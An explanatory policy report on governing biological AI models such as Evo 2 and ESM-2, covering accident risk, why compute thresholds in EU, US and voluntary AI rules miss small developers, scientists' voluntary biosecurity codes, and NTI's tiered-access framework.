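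Chan and colleagues suggest that people with a university-level grounding in biology could benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use AI to cover what they don't know. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so it would gain less in proportion. But even a small improvement there could matter more, because the programme also has the staff, private data and laboratories to use it. The Forum's main concern about such a programme is that agents could extend what experts can do, by helping them search a much larger range of designs and combine tools that are hard to use together.

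Agents also make it harder to say whose product created the danger. A university's protein model may be nearly useless to an amateur, and a company's chatbot may be unable to design a protein without outside software, but the two together may do something that neither developer tested. The Forum says that frontier developers can monitor how their agents use biological tools, but can't monitor all the tools in circulation. If the user runs an open-weight language model as the agent, there may be no company monitoring how it uses those tools.

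### Accidents

Dangerous organisms can escape by accident as well as be released in an attack. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should worry more about mistakes. Misuse is rare, though often more severe than laboratory accidents, which are frequent and usually minor. AI is likely to increase the amount and speed of biological work and to draw in newcomers. Even if the risk of each experiment stayed the same, more experiments would mean more accidents.

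Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about what they call "gray zone" actors, such as under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who handle dangerous materials without proper safety arrangements. Their intentions are harmless or unclear, so a safeguard designed to spot malicious users could easily miss them. This concern complicates some of the sceptics' points, because a lack of laboratory skill makes a deliberate attack less likely to succeed but an accident more likely. A design that fails to do what its maker wanted may also still be harmful.

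Their remedies mostly concern laboratories rather than software. They propose a central register of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted work, containment standards for automated laboratories, and a requirement that anyone seeking access to the riskiest models show evidence of good biosafety practice. How much AI adds to the danger of accidents depends on what the new experiments involve. A laboratory that uses a protein model to test more detergent enzymes adds almost nothing, but one that begins growing altered viruses without adequate containment could add a great deal, even if it is trying to make a vaccine.

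## Why do rules written for large AI companies miss these developers?

Most rules about advanced AI miss the developers of biological models because the rules are either voluntary or limited to certain kinds of model. Company pledges bind only the organisations that sign them, and no university laboratory has signed the main ones. Laws apply more widely. EU law can apply even to a student who gives a model away, but its duties for AI models cover only general-purpose models. The strictest duties, in Europe and in the United States, mostly begin at a level of training computation that no specialised biological model known to Epoch AI has reached.

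Three developers make useful test cases. The largest is the Evo 2 team, centred on the non-profit Arc Institute. The second is a university laboratory that fine-tunes ESM-2, Meta's protein language model, on its own measurements and posts the new weights. The third is a hypothetical group of volunteers with no legal organisation who train a protein model on donated computers and upload it to Hugging Face.

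Several of the rules count training operations, so it helps to know roughly how many each developer uses. A common rule of thumb for models that read sequences is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of letters read in training

Training Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion DNA letters took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the university laboratory fine-tunes a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 on 5,000 protein variants it has measured, each 300 amino acids long, twenty passes over the data take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A volunteer model with a billion parameters, trained on 200 billion letters, would need about 1.2 × 10²¹. These examples span nearly the same range that Epoch AI found, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴, although it could estimate training computation for only a small subset of the models it studied.

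### Pledges and their signatories

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories listed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Almost all are companies, but the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a government-funded research centre, so research institutes can evidently sign.

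However, adding biology institutes to the list would change very little. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models. Meta and Google both signed, but this definition excludes Meta's ESM-2 and Google's AlphaFold 3. It would also exclude Evo 2 if the Arc Institute signed.

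The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which mentions biosecurity by name, has six corporate signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA). According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this. A professor with four doctoral students and a shared server has no such committee, and university governing boards don't normally oversee a laboratory's software releases.

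The accord has a coincidental connection to Evo 2, whose authors include NVIDIA staff and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. But the signatories accepted responsibility for their own companies' technology, their promises concern frontier models, and Arc itself made no promises.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could still punish companies that break a public promise. This wouldn't help much with universities even if they signed, because the FTC's authority generally doesn't cover non-profit organisations.

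November's Paris Call has broader language. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms the accountability of "all actors in the AI ecosystem", according to their role. Those actors surely include a university that publishes a protein model and the website that hosts it. But the declaration's commitment on evaluation covers only frontier models, and its first signatories included four civil society organisations but no universities.

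### The EU AI Act

Developers don't have to sign the EU AI Act for it to apply to them. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) applies it to any "provider", meaning a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model and releases it under its own name, free or paid. The Act calls this release "placing on the market". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the European Commission's examples, which include release through a public catalogue, hub or repository.

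That settles a question the Global Call's wording leaves open. A doctoral student who uploads a general-purpose model's weights to Hugging Face has placed it on the EU market if people there can download it. The volunteers could count as providers too, though the authorities might struggle to decide which of them was responsible.

These developers fall outside the rules because of the kind of model they build. The European Union (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rough test, summarised in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission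 chose those outputs because they suit many different tasks. A smaller model can still count if it is general enough, and a larger one can fall outside the definition if it isn't.

Evo 2 used about twenty times the computation required to qualify as a general-purpose model, but it generates DNA. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) lists weather modelling among the Commission's examples of uses too narrow to qualify, and a model of genomes looks similar. A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 does qualify because it estimates the effects of mutations and writes new sequences for organisms from bacteria to humans, which a biologist might well call distinct tasks. Compared with a chatbot, though, a model that only reads and writes DNA is narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can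 give an authoritative answer.

Even if Evo 2 did count as a general-purpose model, the consequences for biosecurity would be small. Providers of general-purpose models ordinarily have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without monetisation and the weights and architecture are public. The Evo 2 team would probably have to provide a copyright policy and a data summary, neither of which involves checking whether the model could help someone design a virus.

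The Act's duties that bear on weapons apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers, open-source developers included, must test the models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But this power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission couldn't use it against a narrow biological model, however dangerous.

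Under a separate threshold for fine-tuning, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. They then have to document only the changes. Even if ESM-2 were a general-purpose model, the university laboratory's fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the computation used to train it.

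The European Union's Act also excludes models that developers make and put into service solely for scientific research, and it does not regulate other research until a model reaches the market. *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

Open release makes it hard to rely on either exemption. A laboratory loses the pre-market exemption once it posts its model's weights alongside a paper. If the licence lets a drug company use the model commercially, it is doubtful that the model exists solely for research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines these exemptions and argues that the Act often doesn't account for how AI researchers work. For now this uncertainty probably affects biologists little, since few if any of their models meet the general-purpose definition.

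The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems don't cover general protein design either. They apply only to listed uses, such as recruitment or inclusion in a medical device. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has also postponed them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. As enacted, it applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons.

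The law's compute threshold and its definition of a foundation model both keep Stanford, whose researchers worked on Evo 2, outside the law. The definition covers only models that are trained on a broad dataset, adaptable to many tasks and designed for general output. The revenue threshold doesn't exclude Stanford, because the university takes in billions of dollars a year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it has a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and amendments aligned its revenue threshold with California's. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. This exemption makes no difference to biologists yet, because their models are far too small to need it. It would matter if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold and kept the exemption. Neither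 state's law treats developers differently based on whether they publish their models' weights.

Evo 2 would have needed about 4.5 times as much computation to reach Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and about 45 times as much to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs in the high millions of dollars, so a 10²⁵ run would probably cost tens of millions. A well-funded successor to Evo 2 might reach the European threshold, but the European rules would apply only if it also counted as general-purpose.

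| Rule | Evo 2 | University's fine-tuned ESM-2 | Volunteers' protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No: Arc hasn't signed, and the model isn't general-purpose | No: the same reasons, although Meta signed | No: the same reasons |
| White House accord | No: Arc hasn't signed; NVIDIA's promises concern frontier models | No: the university hasn't signed | No: there is no company to sign |
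| EU AI Act, ordinary duties | Probably not: enough computation, but it generates DNA | No: too narrow, and far too little fine-tuning | No: too narrow |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | No: below 10²⁵ and probably not general-purpose | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No: below 10²⁶ and too specialised | No | No |

### Would a lower threshold help?

The United States briefly had a rule that came much closer to covering these developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about large training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

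Even that limit was too high to cover most of the field. RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which is at least 270 times below it. The volunteers' model would be about 80 times below it, and the university's fine-tuning almost a million times below. Evo 2 would have been about 20 times above the limit, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), and Arc released Evo 2 the following month.

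The order might not have covered Evo 2 anyway, because it required "companies" to report and Evo 2 came from a non-profit institute working with several universities. The phrase "biological sequence data" may also exclude some protein-design tools, which learn mainly from three-dimensional structures. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that provides for government review of models before release, but the review is voluntary and limited to "covered frontier models".

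A government could reintroduce the rule with a lower threshold. At 10²⁰ operations, it would cover RoseTTAFold, the volunteers' model and Evo 2, but also many harmless protein models. Whether it covered the university laboratory would depend on which computation the regulator counted, which has little to do with risk. If only the laboratory's own fine-tuning counted, the total would be about 10¹⁷ and the rule wouldn't apply. If the regulator added the computation Meta used to train ESM-2, the laboratory would be over the limit before it had done any work of its own, as would everyone else who fine-tuned the same model.

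Compute thresholds make more sense for chatbots than for biological models. Moulange and colleagues note that large language models trained with more computation tend to perform better and gain new capabilities. Training them also takes thousands of specialised chips, which a regulator can track. Epoch doubts that computation plays the same role in biology, arguing that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more, and that computation may matter even less for the capabilities most relevant to misuse.

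Training a protein model on millions of ordinary enzyme sequences might use 10²² operations, while further training an existing model on scarce laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus might use only 10¹⁸. A biosecurity specialist would want to examine the second model, but a threshold of 10²⁰ operations would cover only the first. Lowering the threshold to 10¹⁷ would cover both, but it would also put nearly every model in the field under the same duty.

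Measuring computation would also be difficult. Epoch could find or estimate it for only some models, partly because biologists use so many different architectures. Requiring developers to report it by law would help, but a small laboratory might have to reconstruct the figure from old server records.

A revived 10²³ rule would still cover some of the largest biological models, including Evo 2. Teams that can pay for such runs can also fill in a report, so the burden would be small. The rule would probably be useful for getting early notice of a few ambitious projects, provided that it bound non-profits and universities as well as companies. It would miss the small, specialised tools that make up much of the concern.

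### Sparing small teams on purpose

Many of these gaps are deliberate. Moulange and colleagues doubt that compute thresholds will work for biological tools, but they acknowledge that such thresholds help spare developers with few resources from burdensome regulation. The Commission gives a similar reason for its one-third rule on fine-tuning, which lets most people build on an existing model without taking on a provider's duties.

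There is a strong case for regulating biological models lightly. Most pose little danger, and an outside audit could easily cost more than the $10,000 it took to train RoseTTAFold. Many of the developers also lack the money and expertise for the cybersecurity that large companies can provide. Applying the White House accord's four layers of control to every protein laboratory would mostly produce paperwork about low-risk models, and some laboratories would stop releasing their models.

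A compute threshold is also easy to plan for, because a laboratory can estimate before a training run whether it will exceed 10²³ operations. Finding out whether a finished model has a dangerous capability may take specialist tests that the laboratory can't run, and a vague rule could deter people whose work is safe.

There are similar reasons to treat open release leniently, since open models let other scientists check and extend published work. But governments haven't worked out where that leniency should end. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. It points out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The paper covers advanced general-purpose AI, where a few large developers at least have safety frameworks to compare.

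These arguments justify leaving out an engineer who fine-tunes a model for laundry enzymes, but not a laboratory whose model predicts how easily a virus spreads. Yet the two might use the same amount of computation, and every rule in the table would treat them the same way. Excluding small developers is a reasonable shortcut when small models are also weak, but a small biological model can be the best available at its task.

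At a June 2025 meeting in Washington, several experts said that many risk frameworks assume dangerous biological capabilities belong to a fairly small number of well-resourced institutions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). They were thinking particularly of chatbots that spread knowledge to new users, but the assumption fits the makers of biological models just as badly. Participants also suggested more rigorous oversight of higher-risk design tools, which would single out developers by what their models can do and spare those with lower-risk tools, such as models for engineering enzymes.

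## What have scientists and research institutions done on their own?

Scientists who build biological AI models have written voluntary codes of conduct, but nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories follow them. A few teams have also tested their models for dangerous capabilities or left hazardous sequences out of the training data. Most published models have no documented safeguard or risk assessment.

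### The protein designers' commitments

In October 2023 David Baker's Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety in protein science. The participants included computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and White House science officials, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the organisers modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Haydon also sat on the panel that prepared the summit's statement.

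The organisers released the statement *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) in March 2024 with more than 100 signatures. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries, though this may include people who signed only as supporters. The statement itself listed 186 signatories on 24 April 2025. Only active developers of AI for predicting or designing biological molecules can sign, but anyone can join the list of supporters.

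The signatories include some of the field's most influential developers, such as Baker, Alexander Rives of the ESM project, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu of the Evo 2 team. Only six of the 186 signatories list an institution in China, although developers in China and the United States together built most of the models in Epoch AI's database. Nobody from BioMap or Tsinghua University, which developed xTrimoPGLM, signed.

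Signatories make ten promises. The most relevant to an AI model is to keep evaluating their protein design software and to "identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". The statement suggests that they test a model before release, fix any meaningful risk, and limit the release if they can't. Signatories also promise to help improve evaluation methods, to review risks at regular secure meetings, and to explain the benefits and risks of their research. They promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to support better screening. The other four promises are to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, help respond to disease outbreaks, report worrying research practices, and revise the commitments and share them with newcomers.

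Suppose a signatory has trained a model in her laboratory that designs proteins to bind to receptors on human cells. Drug developers want such a tool, but some viruses also enter cells by binding to receptors. She has promised to look for meaningful risks, but the statement doesn't specify which tests to run, which results would count as meaningful or who should review them. It calls for assessment by relevant experts, who could be her own colleagues. It also treats openness as the starting point and warns against overstating risks to justify limiting open science. Two signatories with the same model could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing it, and both could reasonably believe they had kept their promise.

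The commitments also have gaps. A model that predicts how easily a virus spreads isn't protein design software in the ordinary sense, so the promise to evaluate may not apply to it. The promise about buying DNA binds only the signatory, so a stranger could download her model and order DNA elsewhere.

The organisers don't intend to enforce any of this, GeekWire reported at the launch. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says a signature doesn't imply endorsement by the signatory's institution. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, which catalogues what developers report doing about misuse, may be the closest thing to public monitoring. According to its entry for AlphaFold 3, for example, the developers acknowledged dual-use risk, consulted experts and ran evaluations. Such a catalogue can show when developers report nothing, but not whether their evaluations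 were any good.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, calls the commitments a crucial first step but argues that voluntary agreements are not enough on their own. Two of its authors had signed the statement as supporters.

### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are three years older and much more general. Scholars at Tianjin University developed an earlier version, which China and Pakistan submitted to a 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2021 the university revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. About twenty international experts reviewed drafts at two online workshops.

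The drafters also worked closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. They did so while the two governments were at odds over biosecurity, especially the origins of Covid-19, as Amber Wang noted in the *South China Morning Post*.

The ten principles in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* cover topics such as ethics, training, managing research risks, sharing results and the role of institutions. Their main purpose is to prevent deliberate misuse, though the guidelines describe preventing accidental harm as equally important. Scientists, institutions and governments can adopt whichever elements suit them.

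China and Pakistan submitted the finished guidelines to the treaty's member states in August 2021 as the basis for a voluntary model code, according to *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2021). The InterAcademy Partnership, which had already endorsed the guidelines, urged the member states to do the same. Endorsement by states would give the guidelines more authority, but they would still be voluntary.

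A university could apply the guidelines to an AI model by asking a laboratory to weigh possible misuse before it uploads the weights. But the guidelines cover biological research in general and contain nothing like the protein designers' promise to evaluate software. A computer scientist who trains a protein model but does no laboratory work may not realise that a code for biologists concerns her. Compliance depends on the institutions and governments that adopt the guidelines. They are only advice unless her university has written them into its own rules, in which case someone there may be able to insist on a review.

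The two codes could complement each other. National academies and at least two governments, including China's, back the Tianjin guidelines, but the guidelines contain little that is specific to AI. The protein designers' commitments are much more specific, but they bind only individuals, few of them in China.

### How many developers follow through?

Few of the developers in Epoch AI's database report any work on misuse, although the database begins about six months after the protein designers published their commitments. Epoch looked for risk assessments before release (such as threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts), evaluations of whether a model can perform a dangerous task, and safeguards such as filtered training data or limits on access.

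Frontier language models account for most of the positive results but only about 2% of the database. The last column below gives the approximate number of other models, calculated from Epoch AI's rounded percentages.

| Documented practice | Share of all models | Frontier language models' share of these | Other models, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | Over half | 17 |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 60% | 12 |
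| Risk-related evaluation before release | 2.3% | 68% | 9 |

Epoch AI also reports that 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other models. The 1.4% fits the whole database (17 of roughly 1,174 models), although it appears in a sentence about the 72 notable models. It can't be a share of the notable models, because only about fifty of them are not frontier language models, and a single one with a safeguard would already make 2%. Among those fifty, the rate is probably at least 8%, or four models. The best-known developers therefore seem to do better than the rest, though most of them still report no safeguard.

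These numbers could be somewhat too low. Epoch AI's staff would catch false reports of safeguards in their manual checks, but not safeguards that the software overlooked. Some developers may also have consulted a biosecurity expert without mentioning it in the paper. But even if the true number of safeguards were three times as high, more than 95% of these models would have none. Epoch didn't judge whether the safeguards work, and fine-tuning can undo some of them.

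A low rate of safeguards across the whole field is weak evidence of negligence, because most biological AI models carry little risk. A laboratory whose model predicts which enzymes survive a hot wash, for example, has no reason to restrict it. A better measure would be the rate among models with worrying capabilities, which Epoch AI doesn't report. It has also removed the safeguard data from the public version of the database, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request them.

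The innocent explanation doesn't account for every model without safeguards, though. Most of the 38 models that used GISAID's virus sequences concern pathogens. Even if all 17 models with safeguards were among those 38, 21 would have none. The real number is higher, because the 17 include Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, which filtered out viral sequences and so aren't among the 38. Many of the 38 may be harmless tools for tracking outbreaks, but these are the models for which one would most expect a record that the developers had considered misuse.

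Low risk can justify releasing a model without safeguards, but a developer can only know the risk is low after considering what the model could do. For an enzyme model, this assessment might take ten minutes and fill one sentence of the paper. Only about a dozen models other than frontier language models have a documented assessment. Some developers surely considered the risks without writing about them, but readers can't tell which ones did.

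Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* to the US standards agency on behalf of members of Rosetta Commons, a network of protein designers, after surveying about fifty researchers. Some respondents had checked individual proteins for toxicity or for the potential to cause allergies or immune reactions, but none described assessing an AI model for risk. The survey wasn't aimed at model developers, so many respondents may only have used models that other people built.

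Curtis and colleagues did know of four teams that had made an effort, including those behind Evo, AlphaFold 3 and ESM3. The fourth is the most relevant to small developers because its work suggests that a university group can do this much without a company's safety department. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viral genomes. They calculated what share of the viruses in their training data infect humans and other mammals, and counted the sequences that appear on watchlists such as the US government's list of bioterrorism agents. Before releasing the code and weights, they also had independent experts consider the model's likely effects.

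But the four teams had no common method. According to Curtis and colleagues, all the evaluations they knew of began after the main training run, and no team had decided in advance what result would make it hold a model back. A team that has spent months on a model and has a paper ready to submit may find it hard to conclude that the model is too dangerous to share.

### Research organisations, funders and journals

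Several organisations have tried to help developers or give them stronger reasons to act. NTI convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, where scientists and policymakers discuss the risks of combining AI with biology. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with the forum, warns that without adequate guardrails, someone might be able to use AI to design a pathogen more dangerous than natural ones within the next few years. About forty people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, whose centre produced the Tianjin guidelines.

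The statement urges governments, industry, academia and philanthropists to develop such guardrails together, but it doesn't commit the signatories to do anything. Most of them work on biosecurity or policy rather than building models, and only one, George Church, also signed the protein designers' commitments as a developer. NTI has since produced a method for screening what users enter into protein design tools, which is of more practical use to developers. NTI's *Risky Business* observes that frontier AI companies have at least begun to address misuse, unlike many developers of biological models.

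The protein designers also held a follow-up workshop in Washington in January 2025, with the vaccine funder CEPI, Sentinel Bio and others. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists sessions on pandemic preparedness, the step from digital design to physical molecule, and how to carry out the commitments. The organisers later published recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*). This is some evidence that work on the 2024 statement continued after its release.

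The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American organisation for researchers in the field, has looked most closely at what academic developers can afford. In its paper *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) argues that managed access is the wrong control for today's tools. His first objection is that universities and funders rarely pay for the servers, software and maintenance staff a laboratory needs to keep its weights private and offer the model through an API. Academics also have no good way to decide which applicants to trust, and they might favour well-known institutions over equally honest researchers elsewhere.

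He also doubts that the benefits of managed access would outweigh its drawbacks. It makes it harder for other scientists to fine-tune a model, combine it with their own software or check the developer's claims. It can also lead other groups to rebuild the restricted model, as the makers of OpenFold did with AlphaFold2. Because security experts haven't defined which capabilities of design tools are dangerous, developers can't know which models to restrict.

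These objections are strong against managed access for every model, but weaker against controlling a few. Rivera himself expects tools that deserve stricter control to appear in the near to medium term, and he suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host them for universities, which would cover most of the cost. Who gets access would depend on how the system was designed. At present, an academic group that wants to restrict a model usually has to pay for it alone. Curtis and colleagues point out that a rule requiring access controls could have a perverse result, because a small group that couldn't run them might not release its model to anyone.

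Funders are well placed to help because they deal with a laboratory before it trains a model. Members of the International Bio Funders Compact, an NTI programme, commit to promoting biosecurity reviews. Curtis and colleagues cite it as a precedent for giving priority to grant applicants who assess the risks of a planned model. They would also like researchers to commit to an evaluation plan in advance, as some scientists already do for experiments, so that models are not assessed only once they are finished. But a private funder's conditions bind only the groups it supports, and a government's grant conditions could cover far more. A group that needs only $10,000 of computing time may also not need a dedicated grant to train its model.

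Journals have power over developers once a project is finished, because academic careers depend on publication. Many expect authors to share code and data so that others can check the results, which generally pushes developers towards openness. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, a group of researchers protested in an open letter. According to Rivera, they complained that even the journal's reviewers hadn't received the code, and that the public server's limit of ten jobs a day prevented a proper test. Google DeepMind then announced that it would release the weights within six months.

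The episode left some scientists more suspicious of safety as a reason for secrecy. In the survey by Curtis and colleagues, most of those who answered the question didn't find past safety justifications for restricting protein design tools credible, and some suspected commercial motives. A journal that lets authors withhold weights for safety reasons therefore needs a way to check those reasons, perhaps through a confidential reviewer with biosecurity expertise. Participants in a 2025 workshop discussed a graduated approach, in which researchers' obligations would depend on how worrying the work is (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). A journal could then ask questions about a model of viral transmission without asking them about enzyme models.

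### Why voluntary duties are hard to keep

A developer who takes the commitments seriously bears the burden herself, while everyone shares the benefits. Other scientists cite and build on models they can download, and those citations help her students find jobs. A careful safety evaluation may delay the paper by months, during which a rival laboratory could publish a similar model. She has little to show for an evaluation that finds no problems, and she may have to hold back her best work if it does find one. Even careful, well-meaning developers can therefore keep putting evaluations off.

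Limited funding also makes it harder for researchers to evaluate risks. Curtis and colleagues note that researchers in universities and companies often lack the time, resources and incentives for policy work. Risk evaluations are no easier to fit in. A grant for designing enzymes covers only that work, so the money to hire a virologist to examine the finished model would have to come out of the same budget. Laboratory tests of a dangerous capability would be expensive and could themselves be hazardous.

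University laboratories also have high staff turnover. The head of the group signs the pledge, but a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher may train the model, upload the weights and leave a year later. The next student may never have heard of the commitments. The signatories anticipated this and promised to share the commitments with new members of the field, but EBRC's *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource* (2025) reports that biosecurity and bioethics are not well integrated into how researchers learn their work. The pledge is also personal, so it moves with a signatory who changes jobs, even though her old laboratory's models stay online.

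Defenders of self-governance argue that the people who build a model usually understand it better than a regulator would, and can change their practices faster than a legislature can change a law. Most respondents to the survey by Curtis and colleagues felt able to judge the safety and security implications of their own research, but none of them reported assessing a model, which makes their confidence less reassuring. A developer who knows how a protein model works may also need outside help to understand what an attacker would want from it.

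Another reply is that protein designers are right to focus on DNA suppliers. A design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the field's efforts may do more good there than at the sites that host models. Developers of screening software can also use open models to recognise dangerous proteins that resemble nothing on existing lists. Rivera accepts that synthesis screening is essential but describes it as one of the last checkpoints before someone could build a hazard. He also wants to catch dangerous designs earlier, particularly since better models will reduce the number of designs an attacker has to make and test.

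The best argument for voluntary action may be that it has already produced things a law could later use. The Evo and ESM3 teams showed that a developer can leave out viral data without much loss of general performance, and the Wisconsin group provided an example of a modest assessment. Haydon told GeekWire that implementation was the next and most important step, and that he expected to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. Asilomar is a precedent for this. In 1976, the year after the conference, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research and made compliance a condition of its grants.

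## How would tiered access to a biological AI model work?

Tiered access means stricter conditions for riskier models, and stricter conditions for downloading a model than for querying it on someone else's server. The most detailed plan is Carter and Butchello's January 2026 framework for NTI, which is voluntary guidance for developers, funders and the platforms that host models. It draws on interviews with 15 experts and on six case studies of organisations that had managed access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. Under the framework, a developer assigns the model to one of four risk levels, decides whether to release the model itself or only offer access through an API, and then checks applicants.

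### Choosing a risk level

| Risk level | NTI's example |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
| 2, low | A large model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, which works across many kinds of organism but has no experimental validation |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and that probably wouldn't work for other viruses |
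| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |

The developer starts by considering how someone might misuse the model. Carter and Butchello list possible misuses for eight categories of tools, adapted from the Global Risk Index. A model that could contribute substantially to one of these misuses belongs above level 1.

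The level may then rise for any of three reasons. The first is new experimental data. Measurements of pathogens are scarce, so a model trained or tested on new measurements may be able to do things that no other model can. The second is that the model produces working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them. The third is that the model works across many organisms. These features matter much less in a model with no obvious misuse. For example, the detergent engineer's protein model learned from new measurements of her enzyme, but it would presumably stay at level 1.

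The framework has no formula for combining these considerations. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they recognise that many developers can't get one. Evo 2's level, for example, is uncertain. It looks like the level 2 example, a broad model of genomes. But researchers have since used fine-tuned versions to make working phages, and this experimental validation of novel designs could justify a higher level. However, phages don't infect people, and the developers excluded the viruses that do from the training data. Even at level 2, the framework would limit downloads to identifiable, legitimate users, whereas anyone can download Evo 2 today.

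A month after the framework appeared, Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI that the organisation would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Downloading, querying and checking

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may query it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
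| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, keeping the model behind an API relaxes the conditions by one level, because the host can see what people do with the model. Even simple monitoring helps. For example, a host can count queries and ask anyone who sends an unusual number for more proof of identity, or flag a request that involves a high-risk pathogen when the tool is meant for general use. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

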